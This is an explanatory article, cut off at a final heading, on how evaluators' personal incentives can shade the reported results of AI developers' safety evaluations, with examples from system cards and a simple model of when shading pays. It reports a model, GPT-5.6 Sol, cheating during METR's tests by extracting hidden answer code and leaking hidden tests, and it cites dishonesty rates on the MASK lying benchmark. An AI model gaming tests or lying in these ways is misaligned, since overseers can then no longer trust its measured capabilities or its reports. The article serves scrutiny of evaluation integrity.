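# How personal incentives can bias the reported results of AI safety evaluations at developer companies

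## What is a safety evaluation, and what do the people who run it stand to gain or lose?

A safety evaluation is a test, or a structured judgement, of whether an AI model has dangerous capabilities or behaves in dangerous ways. An evaluator might ask whether a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a computer network without help. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, run many of these tests on their own models before putting them on sale. Most of the people who design, run, interpret and sign off the tests earn a salary from the company, and many own part of it.

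They therefore have a conflict of interest, because their private rewards could give them a reason to report inaccurately. Auditors and drug researchers have long had similar conflicts. A conflict of interest doesn't prove that any particular result is biased, since a person can report a finding honestly even when they stand to lose money from it. How often AI evaluators do so is an open question. No published experiment appears to have varied the rewards of a developer's own evaluators and measured the effect on their findings. Much better information is available about the rewards themselves, especially since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026.

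### From the test to the release

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can attack computer networks by itself. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A research team designs the test. It builds 40 practice break-ins, defines success, and decides in advance that 20 successes would be a warning sign. Engineers then run the model. A model seldom shows its full ability on a first attempt with a bare instruction, so the engineers also try to bring it out. This work, called elicitation, includes writing better prompts, supplying tools, allowing repeated attempts, and sometimes training the model further on similar tasks. Time and budget limit how much of it they do, and weak elicitation produces a low score that is poor evidence of what the model could do for someone who tried harder.

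Suppose the model completes 14 of the 40 practice break-ins. The team that ran the test usually works with specialists in the field to judge what that result means for real networks with real defenders. A manager or risk committee then reviews their judgement and can ask for more runs, dispute the interpretation or approve it. Staff write the result into the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results at release, where they may summarise months of work in a paragraph and a chart. Senior executives decide whether to release the model, and they rely mostly on the conclusion because they don't have time to read thousands of pages of transcripts.

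Arrangements differ between companies, and outside organisations also run tests with whatever access the developer grants them. In general, though, each person in the chain depends on the honesty of the people before them and has some discretion.

### Why a rule-out is worth money

A high score can be a burden to a developer because of its safety framework, the commitments it has published on what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. A safety framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. A finding that a model has not reached a threshold is called a rule-out.

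With a rule-out, the company in the example can launch on schedule. Without one, it may have to tighten security against theft of the model, add filters that turn away some paying customers' requests, release the model only to selected users, or delay the launch. Each of these takes engineering time or reduces sales. The sales are large. Gulf News, in *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, put Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Sales also seem to depend on having a competitive model on the market at the right time. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, linked the company's slower growth that quarter to a period when its models compared badly with rivals', and expected the newer Claude Opus 5.5 to repair the damage. This is one commentator's interpretation, and it can't be used to calculate how much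 money a company would lose by crossing a single threshold. But if a few months of weaker models can slow the growth of a company this size, delaying its best model for that long could too.

The incentive described so far is the company's, and it can change a result only through people, who respond to orders or to what they personally stand to gain or lose. Their personal interests can differ from the company's. A company with a long horizon may want strict accuracy, because a disaster would cost it more than a delay, while the manager responsible for this quarter's launch wants the evaluation to rule out danger quickly. Or the company may be in a hurry, while an evaluator who plans to move to a non-profit next year would benefit from a reputation for toughness.

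### What the individual stands to gain or lose

Some of the incentives evaluators face are common to any office job. Their bonuses and promotions depend on managers, who may also be responsible for meeting the launch date. Evaluators are also under pressure to avoid delays, because a test that needs three more weeks holds up everyone who has finished their part. Loyalty matters too, since the people who trained the model are colleagues and often friends, and an unwelcome finding can spoil a year of their work. An evaluator who makes too much trouble may fear being fired and losing both their salary and any unvested shares, which the company has promised but the employee earns only by staying.

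Outside evaluators avoid most of these incentives, but they need the developer's permission to test the next model, and some also need the next contract. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work within a developer, with access close to an employee's. They could face the same problem, though that would depend largely on who pays them and who can end the arrangement.

These are possible pressures, inferred from how employment works in general. This list does not show how strong any of them is, and the reported cases of pressure inside AI companies need to be assessed separately. Equity is the only item on the list whose value outsiders can put figures on.

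### Staff shares at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including staff options and restricted shares. According to Gulf News, the offering made thousands of employees millionaires. The company had only about 5,300 employees at the end of September, by thezvi's reading of its filing, so large personal stakes are common there, even below senior management.

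Anthropic's leaders do hold far more stock. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, for about $280 million apiece. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, still held 202.8 million shares and share units directly and another 35.9 million through trusts after the sale, according to the regulatory filing used in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*. The stock closed at $97.17 on its first day and at $81.91 on 24 November, which reduced the value of his holding by roughly $3.6 billion on paper.

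For a more ordinary case, take an imaginary evaluator with 20,000 shares, worth $1.66 million at the offer price. If news of a delayed model lowered that price by 5%, she would lose $83,000. The fall in the first week of trading would have cost her about $305,000. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes that fall to inflation figures, tariffs and a scandal at the chip maker Nvidia, and does not mention safety tests. One test result is thus a small part of what moves her wealth, but it is the only part she can influence.

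Anthropic's rules on selling affect this more than one might expect. Mint, in *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, drew partly on Business Insider to describe them:

- Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing.
- They may sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results, early in 2027.
- After that most of them must use a "10b5-1 plan", named after an American securities rule. The employee fixes the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale in writing beforehand. American rules demand at least 30 days between the plan and the sale, and Anthropic makes many of its staff wait 60.

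Other large technology companies generally reserve such plans for senior executives. Anthropic's plan is meant to prevent insider trading and to let managers speak openly to staff about sensitive matters. An evaluator who learns privately that a new model has crossed a threshold cannot sell before the public finds out, so any fall in the price reduces the value of the shares she still holds. This prevents her from trading on a bad result, but she still has a reason to soften it. If she wants to have less money at stake in her findings, she can sell up to 45% of her shares in the two early windows.

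The founders have to wait longer. According to the prospectus schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, their remaining shares generally stay locked until the results for the third quarter of 2027 or the 365th day after the prospectus, whichever comes first. They may transfer up to 29% earlier, after the first-quarter results or the 180th day. The people with the most authority over a release therefore have to stay exposed to the share price the longest.

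OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but remained unlisted. Its staff can sell their shares when the company arranges a sale. Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports, citing people familiar with the deal, that in August 2026 the company bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) lists two smaller, earlier rounds, one of $1.5 billion in November 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion and one of $6.6 billion in October 2025 at $500 billion.

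Anthropic used to work the same way. In May 2025 it let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, at a company valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In February 2026 it offered to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to Gülen (2026), *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*, which cites Bloomberg. The company's valuation rose about 24-fold between the first of these sales and the listing, though each share gained less because the company issued new ones. Employees who kept their shares made large gains and saw how much a run of successful launches can be worth.

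### Should safety staff hold shares at all?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set off an unusually frank argument about personal incentives when he joined Anthropic in November 2025, after almost seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. His job was to help design the document describing the character and conduct of the company's model, Claude. He wrote publicly that AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He also wrote that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or watch the shares lose their value, but that some risk of distortion would remain.

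A critic replied that this was not enough, and that anyone who takes a job judging a model's safety should first make sure that an adverse judgement would not cost them a fortune. Carlsmith largely accepted the premise. He distinguished two ways shares could do harm. They might bias a person's beliefs, for instance about the result of a safety evaluation, or the person might see the truth and still choose what was best for a shareholder over what was best for the world. He thought refusing the shares would help with both, although a cash salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble. His reasons for taking them were the good the money could do through donations and, he admitted, his own security, freedom and family. He decided to accept the shares for now and to reconsider as he learned more about the role.

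One of his new colleagues at Anthropic went further and doubted that the shares mattered much. He had pledged half of his own to charity. He said he did not notice himself thinking about their value when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. He thought that friends, colleagues, status and even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco distorted people's views far more. He added that colleagues who shared his charitable aims held vastly more stock than he did, so he would want Anthropic to prosper for the sake of those causes whether or not he kept his own shares.

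Another participant replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, and the colleague conceded that outsiders had no particular reason to believe him. That seems right, since a biased person and an unbiased one would both report noticing no influence. His claim about social surroundings is more serious, but it supports a narrower conclusion than he drew. If most of the distortion comes from colleagues and status, taking away the shares leaves most of it in place. But the shares could still bias results, and they are much easier to change than somebody's friends.

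One argument in favour of shares is that they make an evaluator's warnings more believable. An evaluator with a large stake who says "stop" is speaking against her own financial interest, which sends a stronger signal than the same warning from someone with nothing to lose. The participant who raised this thought that it works mainly inside the company, where the evaluator can tell colleagues that she will lose money along with them. Outsiders struggle to tell what serves a developer's interest, and many already suspect that talk of catastrophe is a form of advertising. The argument also applies only to warnings that people actually give. If shares make some evaluators keep quiet, there will be fewer warnings, though the remaining ones may well be more credible.

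Carlsmith separated the personal choice from company policy. A company could pay everyone in cash, or it could pay only its safety staff in cash, at the same overall level as their colleagues. If it does neither, safety staff who decline shares take a large pay cut, and he worried that expecting them to do so would drive good researchers into other work. In principle, equal pay in cash looks like the strongest option because it removes exposure to the share price without penalising people who choose safety work, but it would not address promotion, loyalty or the fear of dismissal.

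Anthropic already applies the principle to one body, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to elect a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust's members as "financially disinterested trustees". But these trustees presumably learn about a model largely from people who own shares.

### Rewards for finding danger

Personal incentives can also favour alarming results. A safety team that finds something alarming gets attention from executives and journalists, and has a good case for more staff and computing power the next year. A team that repeatedly finds nothing wrong may have trouble defending its budget. Researchers who want the respect of the wider AI safety community can earn it with a frightening result, and an outside testing organisation that relies on donations has similar reasons to find one. Evaluators may also lean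 towards caution to protect themselves, since people will blame them more readily for missing a danger than for being too cautious.

A company may profit from alarm as well, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. But the audience seems to make a difference. In Anthropic's documents for investors, thezvi found only brief mentions of existential risk and thought that the company played down the danger a good deal.

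This isn't evidence that evaluators do exaggerate, and we can't infer the direction of a bias just from the existence of an incentive. An engineer facing a launch deadline and a research head seeking funding may work on the same test and want opposite results. Near a release, when delay is most expensive, equity and deadlines probably favour finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability in most cases. The rewards for raising alarm probably have more influence on research papers published between releases. This is conjecture, but someone could test it by comparing what the same people report in the two settings.

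### Error, shading and fabrication

An evaluation can produce a wrong result for several reasons, and only some of them involve incentives. In the earlier example, the model completed 14 of 40 practice break-ins, below the warning line of 20, but it might have completed 22 if everything had been working properly.

If a faulty tool cut the model off in the middle of some runs and nobody noticed, that is an honest error. Suppose instead that an engineer noticed that several runs had ended strangely, but she reflected that models often fail in strange ways, remembered the launch date, and let the failures stand. This is shading: she has reported a result as more welcome than the evidence warrants, without inventing any data. She may believe that she made a sound technical decision, in which case she has engaged in motivated reasoning: without realising it, she weighed the evidence in favour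 of the conclusion she wanted. If the logs show 22 successes and somebody writes down 14, that is fabrication.

The system card contains the same number in all three versions. Fabrication is the easiest to prove, because any colleague with access can compare the report with the logs and see that they contradict each other. Shading leaves no such contradiction, and the engineer could defend her decision if anyone asked.

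Honest mistakes are hard to distinguish from bias because both push results in the same direction. Broken tools, clumsy prompts and too few attempts nearly always make a model look less capable than it is, so a hurried team with no personal stake would also conclude too often that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A run of low scores is therefore weak evidence that anyone's shares or career influenced the result. Stronger evidence would be evaluators searching hard for faults in the test after a high score but accepting a low score without the same scrutiny.

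## At which steps can a result be shaded without a false number?

An evaluation involves many decisions like the engineer's choice to let the strange runs stand, and few of them have a single right answer. Evaluators choose the tasks, the copy of the model, the amount of elicitation, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the threshold. They or their managers then decide which models the threshold covers, which runs to publish and how to phrase the finding. Someone who wanted a reassuring result could choose the convenient option each time, give a respectable reason for it, and still report only true numbers.

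Outsiders can tell from developers' own documents how much some of these decisions change a result, but not why people made them. In several cases, the company chose the option that made its model look more dangerous.

### Choosing the tasks

A team can't test for everything, so it has to set priorities. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that it runs no chemical-weapons tests of its own because it puts biological risks first. That seems a sensible use of limited staff, since a virus, unlike a chemical, can spread from person to person. It also means that the card cannot contain an alarming result from an in-house chemical test.

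Teams also retire tests. Evaluators call a test saturated when models score so well on it that another high score adds no information. Anthropic left out the biology tests that its previous model, Opus 4.5, had saturated, and announced that it would discontinue a set of AI research tasks for the same reason. Both decisions seem reasonable, but if a team keeps retiring the tests its models pass, only the tests they still fail and whatever rests on expert judgement will remain. Over several releases, the reported results could look more reassuring even as the models become more capable.

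A patient reader can spot a retired test by comparing a model card with the previous one, but can't detect a test that someone proposed and nobody built.

### Choosing the copy of the model

Training produces a series of saved copies of a model (snapshots), and a developer may also keep versions without safety training, which refuse fewer requests. These copies can differ in ability. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4.6 did better in biology and others in hacking or independent work. An evaluator could reasonably test only the copy that will be sold, since customers won't use the others. Anthropic was stricter and counted the best score that any snapshot achieved.

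The same choice comes up within a single product when it has several modes. xAI's Grok 4 Fast can answer with or without a stage of reasoning first. xAI tests its models with MASK, which puts a model under pressure to lie and compares its answer with the one it gives without pressure. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model contradicts its own stated belief. *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue, lists a rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without. xAI's own limit at the time was 50%, so the model met it only with reasoning turned on. xAI judged the overall risk to be low in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025).

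When a developer updates a model, it has to decide whether old results still apply. Gallagher describes a dispute over this from February 2026 in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied, then added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects, based on the dates and scores, that the updated mode had been running on the new model all along. She writes for The Midas Project, which campaigns on this subject.

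Reusing a recent evaluation saves weeks of work and is often fine when the model has changed little. Readers are best protected when the model card names the snapshot and mode used for each result. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) does this fairly well, reporting that xAI ran its misuse and honesty tests on the final model and its dangerous-capability tests on a near-final one.

### How much elicitation

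The Opus 4.6 card contains an example of what extra effort can do. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had to speed up kernels, which are small programs that carry out heavy calculations on a chip. Its score was the speed-up it achieved. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about one hour for a 4-fold speed-up, eight hours for 200-fold and 40 hours for 300-fold.

The team ran the model inside a scaffold, software that gives a model tools and instructions and lets it work in many steps. The best result was a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. By these measurements, the same model did a little less than a day's expert work with the standard scaffold and more than a week's with the experimental one.

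The model's mean score had already passed this test's threshold of a 100-fold speed-up, so the new scaffold did not change the formal verdict. But the result also mattered for whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the capability threshold that the company calls AI R&D-4. Anthropic concluded that it could not, mainly based on a staff survey, but called this conclusion more tenuous than for any previous model and cited the 427-fold result as one reason.

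The team would have had good reasons to stop at the standard scaffold, since a fixed setup keeps scores comparable with those of earlier models and nobody can try every possible tool before a launch. If it had stopped there, the card's figure of 190 would have been accurate, but readers would have had no way of knowing that a better scaffold could more than double it.

Readers cannot correct for weak elicitation by adding a standard margin, because extra effort sometimes adds little. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, Anthropic found that a prompt urging the model to use its tools more than 100 times raised the score only from 80.8% to 81.4%. A card can record the scaffold, the prompts and the number of rounds of improvement. Outsiders can then try harder once the model is on sale, but by then the developer has already decided to release it.

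### How many attempts

A model's answers vary from run to run, so repeated runs of one test produce different scores. In the example of the 40 practice break-ins, the warning line is 20 successes, or 50%. If the model's true success rate on such tasks is 55% and each attempt is independent, it will solve 22 on average, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 3.1. A single run will score 19 or lower, below the warning line, about 21% of the time.

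If the team runs the whole test three times, and each run has a 79% chance of reaching the line, the chance that all three do is 0.79³, or about 49%. In the other 51% of cases, at least one run falls below the line, so a team that can decide afterwards which run was the proper one can report a reassuring score even though the model is over the line. The team needs only a reason to distrust the other runs, and a server fault or an awkward prompt will usually provide one.

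Small choices also add up. If hasty prompting lowers the model's success rate from 55% to 50%, the chance that at least one of three runs scores below the threshold rises to 82%.

The rule for combining runs greatly affects the reported result, as the table shows for one model slightly above the threshold and one slightly below it.

| Rule for reporting three runs | Chance that a 55% model appears to be below the line | Chance that a 45% model appears to reach it |
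|---|---|---|
| Report the first run only | 21% | 32% |
| Pool all 120 attempts | 12% | 16% |
| Report the highest run | 1% | 68% |
| Report the lowest run | 51% | 3% |

Reporting the highest run is the cautious rule, but it produces many false alarms. Pooling the runs gives the best estimate of the model's usual performance. An evaluator can defend either rule if she commits to it before seeing the scores. The calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If the model always solves some tasks and never solves others, its scores will vary less between runs, and an evaluator will gain less by choosing among them.

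Anthropic ran 30 trials of each of its tests of independent AI research and engineering, and for most of them it reported the highest score. For a set of 45 hard programming problems, it instead reported the average, and Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 problems, below the threshold of 22.5. There was a reason to use the average, since the threshold concerned what the model could do reliably, but the best single trial may well have passed. The result had little practical effect because Anthropic had already met the requirements attached to that threshold.

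A careful reader can infer from the figure in the card that the number of trials probably changed. Anthropic defined the threshold as an average over 10 trials, but 10 whole numbers cannot average 21.24. The figure probably comes from 25 trials, which can produce that average and which the company used when it ran the full benchmark. If so, the larger sample was better evidence than the one Anthropic had promised, and the change does not look self-serving. But a self-serving change in the number of trials could look much the same.

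### What counts as a success

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried in June 2026 to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. This was difficult to measure because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it slipped code that revealed the hidden tests into its trial submissions.

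The time horizon depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

There is a case for counting runs in which the model cheated as failures, counting them as successes, or leaving them out. They are failures in the sense that the task was to solve the problem within the rules. Counting them as successes may tell us more about danger, since an attacker cares only whether the model gets the result. The reason to leave them out is that a model that cheats hasn't shown whether it could have done the work honestly, but doing so left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks.

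METR normally counts cheating as failure, which here gives the lowest of the three figures. This was already its standard rule, so METR can't have picked it to flatter this model. It published all three figures and called none of them robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based that judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

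Evaluators can also close the loophole and run the task again. After releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its cheating detector and found 11 unintended solutions in one version of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. It blocked the leaked answers and repeated those problems, and the model solved eight of them properly. In a different version of the test, the detector flagged three solutions, and the company marked them wrong without repeating the problems. Both scores fell by 0.24 percentage points. BrowseComp measures general ability, and no safety finding depended on the correction, but the card's list of changes includes both treatments together.

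Choosing the weights for a combined score also involves judgement. Anthropic combined a group of AI research tasks into one score, giving more weight to tasks of higher quality and to those that better covered the skills its researchers need. Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124. Anthropic had set 0.6 as the level below which it could confidently rule out AI R&D-4, and it acknowledged that the line between weak and strong performance was subjective. Slightly different weights might have put the score below 0.6. Anthropic kept the unwelcome score, but an outsider would need the score for every task to work out how much the weighting affected it.

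### Where the threshold lies

A developer usually learns more about a threat between one model and the next, and it has good reason to change a threshold that its experts no longer believe in. In one of Anthropic's biology trials, people with PhD-level expertise used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted the critical failures in each protocol, out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, the company had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 for Opus 4.6, saying that this better reflected the obstacles people face when they try a protocol in a laboratory.

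Fewer critical failures indicate a more helpful and therefore more dangerous model. The new threshold requires fewer failures than the old one, so it is harder to cross. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, which crosses neither threshold, so the change did not affect the verdict. But a later model that averaged three would cross the old threshold and not the new one.

In the card, Anthropic stated both thresholds and its reason for the change, and noted that the groups had worked for different lengths of time. Participants given two days with Opus 4 averaged 8.4 critical failures, those given four days with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, and those given three days with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. More time went with fewer failures, but the models also differed, so the two effects can't be separated. The length of a trial can therefore affect whether a model crosses a threshold, even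 when the threshold doesn't mention it.

A threshold can also have more than one condition. Anthropic asked 20 biologists with PhDs to design new biological workflows, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. It decided beforehand that it would consider the result worrying only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders broadly judged no plan highly creative or likely to succeed. If Anthropic had required only a significant difference, it might have had to report that the model crossed the threshold. Because it set both conditions in advance, it can't have added the second one to avoid reporting that.

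### Which models the threshold covers

xAI (2025) set an unusually clear limit in its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025. To deploy a system, the company required a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on MASK. Six days later it dated the model card for Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, whose rate was 71.9%.

In the card, xAI reported a score well over its limit but never mentioned the limit. It argued that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Gallagher writes that xAI justified the release by arguing that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. xAI's documents don't quite support this, since xAI made no exception for coding models when it set the limit and did not claim one in the card. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on LessWrong, read the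 limit as unconditional and noted that xAI had not directly acknowledged breaking it.

The explanation has some merit. MASK consists of questions and answers, and xAI ran it without the software that lets the model read and edit code, so the score may be a poor guide to how the model behaves when coding. But earlier in the same card, xAI said it ran most of the tests it had used on its main model, Grok 4, because people could use the new model for general chat. Gallagher adds that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when the model acts on its own, as a coding agent does.

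xAI later changed the test, and then it changed the limit. xAI (2025) kept the one-in-two rule when it updated its framework in December. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, the company used "a modified version" of the MASK questions without specifying the modification. When xAI (2026) rewrote the framework in June, its section on loss of control no longer contained a number, and the final decision was to reflect "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In July came xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5, with a new scoring rule that does not count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

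| Date | Model | Dishonesty rate | Test | xAI's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK | Under 50% |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified MASK | Under 50% |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK with role-play excluded | No figure in the section on loss of control |

The role-play rule is reasonable, since speaking a character's lines isn't lying. But xAI gave no score for Grok 4.5 under the old rule, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% comes from a more honest model and how much from the new scoring.

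Companies can also disagree with their critics about what a published rule covers. In February 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, this should have triggered the safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework against a model that pursues its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside commentators found the wording clear. Anyone who reads the framework and the model's system card together can easily see such a disagreement, but nobody outside the company has the authority to settle it before the release.

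### Which runs reach the public

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, shows how developers can publish results selectively. Visitors to the site compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large developers could test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

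Testing several variants and reporting only the highest score can benefit a developer through luck alone. If 27 variants were equally good, their measured scores would still differ, depending on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked. If these errors followed a normal distribution, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations above the variants' common mean. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the developer would gain about 20 points without altering a vote or improving a model. Real variants do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine.

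This evidence concerns capability rankings, where developers want high scores. It does not show that anyone selects safety results in the same way. By the same arithmetic, though, a developer that ran a dangerous-capability test on 27 equally able variants and published the lowest score would report a figure about two standard deviations too low.

Developers have good reasons not to publish every run. Engineers try out a test many times while they are fixing it, and a card that listed every abandoned attempt would be unreadable. This makes a missing run the hardest kind of shading to detect. Occasionally the gap is visible, as with Grok 4.20, which has a mode in which several copies of the model work together. xAI left the MASK result for that mode blank, explaining that the test requires instructions that interfere with those of the individual copies. Usually there is no blank, and a reader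 can only check whether the developer has stated how many runs it carried out.

Developers may also have a say over what outsiders publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the staff would check only for confidential material. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review, but it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. If OpenAI had used that right, the public might never have learned that a conclusion had been withheld.

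### How the finding is worded

If a model completes 14 of 40 practice break-ins, a report writer can truthfully say that it "failed at most of the attacks" or that it "broke into 14 networks without help". An executive with only five minutes to read the report would probably think differently about the launch depending on which description it used. The writer has to choose some description, because the number alone means little to anyone who doesn't know the test.

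The wording in the Opus 4.6 card is sometimes more alarming than it needed to be. The model scored 0.79 on a set of influenza tasks where 0.8 would have called for stronger safeguards, and Anthropic described it as at the threshold, though "below" would have been equally accurate. In its summary of the AI research tasks, the company named only one on which the model had missed the threshold. The detailed results show that it also missed the threshold on a programming task, where it passed 66% of the complex tests and needed 90%. The omission, which looks like a mistake, made the model appear more capable than it was.

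xAI's choice of words was more comfortable. In the same card that contained the 71.9% dishonesty rate, xAI rated the overall danger from Grok Code Fast 1 as low, both for misuse and for losing control of the model. For Grok 4.5, xAI described the dishonesty score as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". With a score of 0.67% the distinction made no practical difference, but it would let the company release a future model with a much worse score without failing anything.

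Wording is the easiest of these choices for an outsider to check, as long as the number appears near the sentence that describes it. Doubts tend to get lost when someone shortens the text. Anthropic discussed at several points in its system card how hard it had become to rule out that the model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. In the abstract, the only part many readers will see, it gave the release decision and the level of safeguards but omitted that doubt.

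## When does a reporter shade a result, and does it take bad faith?

An evaluator who drops a doubt from the abstract, or accepts a suspiciously low score, may know she is shading the result, or may sincerely believe she made a good technical decision. Economists have mostly written about people who misreport on purpose, after weighing the gain against the risk of getting caught. Psychologists have paid more attention to motivated reasoning, which people don't notice in themselves. It matters which is more common at AI developers, because the threat of punishment can deter deliberate misreporting but may not affect someone who thinks she is being honest.

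The experiments on both explanations come from outside AI. Most participants were students or members of the public playing for small sums, though one experiment used professional auditors. Applying the results to an evaluator who holds a million dollars in shares is reasoning by analogy.

### Shading as a calculation

Suppose an evaluator sees a score *s* on a test of a dangerous capability, and *s* is above the threshold *T*. If her report puts the result below *T*, she gains *G*, which might be a bonus, a higher share price or a grateful manager. Bending the result also costs her something. She has to find a respectable reason to discount some of the runs, and then she has to live with having done it. Moving a result by one point is easy and moving it by ten is hard, so we can write this cost as *k*(*s* − *T*)², where *k* measures how hard she finds it. With probability *p* somebody finds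 out, and she loses *L*. Shading pays when

*G* > *k*(*s* − *T*)² + *pL*

or, rearranged, when the score is less than √((*G* − *pL*)/*k*) points above the threshold.

If *G* = 100, *pL* = 20 and *k* = 5, in any units, the limit is √(80/5) = 4. She reports results less than 4 points above the threshold as below it, and reports anything higher than 4 points above honestly. At exactly 4 points, she is indifferent. The next table changes one number at a time.

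| Case | Largest gap she will shade |
|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 4.0 points |
| Gain doubles to 200 | 6.0 points |
| Expected penalty doubles to 40 | 3.5 points |
| Expected penalty rises to 100 | 0 |
| Bending becomes four times as hard (*k* = 20) | 2.0 points |

Doubling the expected penalty hardly helps, because it was small compared with the gain. Shading stops altogether only when *pL* reaches *G*. If the chance of detection is 2%, the penalty must be 5,000, or 50 times the gain. Since shading leaves no contradiction between the report and the logs, *p* is probably low for most of the choices an evaluator makes. The value of *k* depends partly on her conscience and partly on the method. If her team fixed the number of runs and the scoring rule in advance, she has fewer respectable excuses.

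### Results that pile up under the threshold

If many evaluators calculated like this, their published scores would pile up just below the threshold and leave a gap just above it, a pattern economists call bunching. Suppose honest reporting would put five results in every one-point band on either side of the threshold. Evaluators whose scores are up to 4 points above the threshold move them just below it, and no further, because each extra point of shading would leave them worse off. The band just below the threshold then holds 25 results instead of five, and the four bands above it are empty. Real evaluators would differ in what they gain and how much shading they will tolerate, which would blur the gap, but some pile-up should remain. Researchers can look for it in fields that produce thousands of comparable figures, such as company accounts.

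AI developers publish far too few results to detect shading this way. Suppose that honest scores close to a threshold fall on either side equally often, and that shading moves half of those just above it to just below. Then 75% of close results would be below the threshold instead of 50%, and a researcher would need about 30 close results to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If shading moves only a quarter of the scores just above the threshold, she would need about 125. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 described above include three close ones: the influenza tasks and the hard programming problems, both just below their thresholds, and the combined AI research score, just above its threshold. At three close results per system card, the researcher would need ten cards to detect the heavier shading and more than 40 to detect the milder shading.

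She also couldn't simply pool the cards, because developers retire tests, move thresholds and report some findings only as expert judgements. The assumption of an even split is doubtful too, since a team that designs a test for future models will naturally set a threshold that today's models don't reach. Even a clear pile-up wouldn't show that anyone had shaded results deliberately. An evaluator who in good faith reruns a test whenever the score looks too high, and stops when it looks right, would produce the same pattern.

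### A deal between the evaluator and the team

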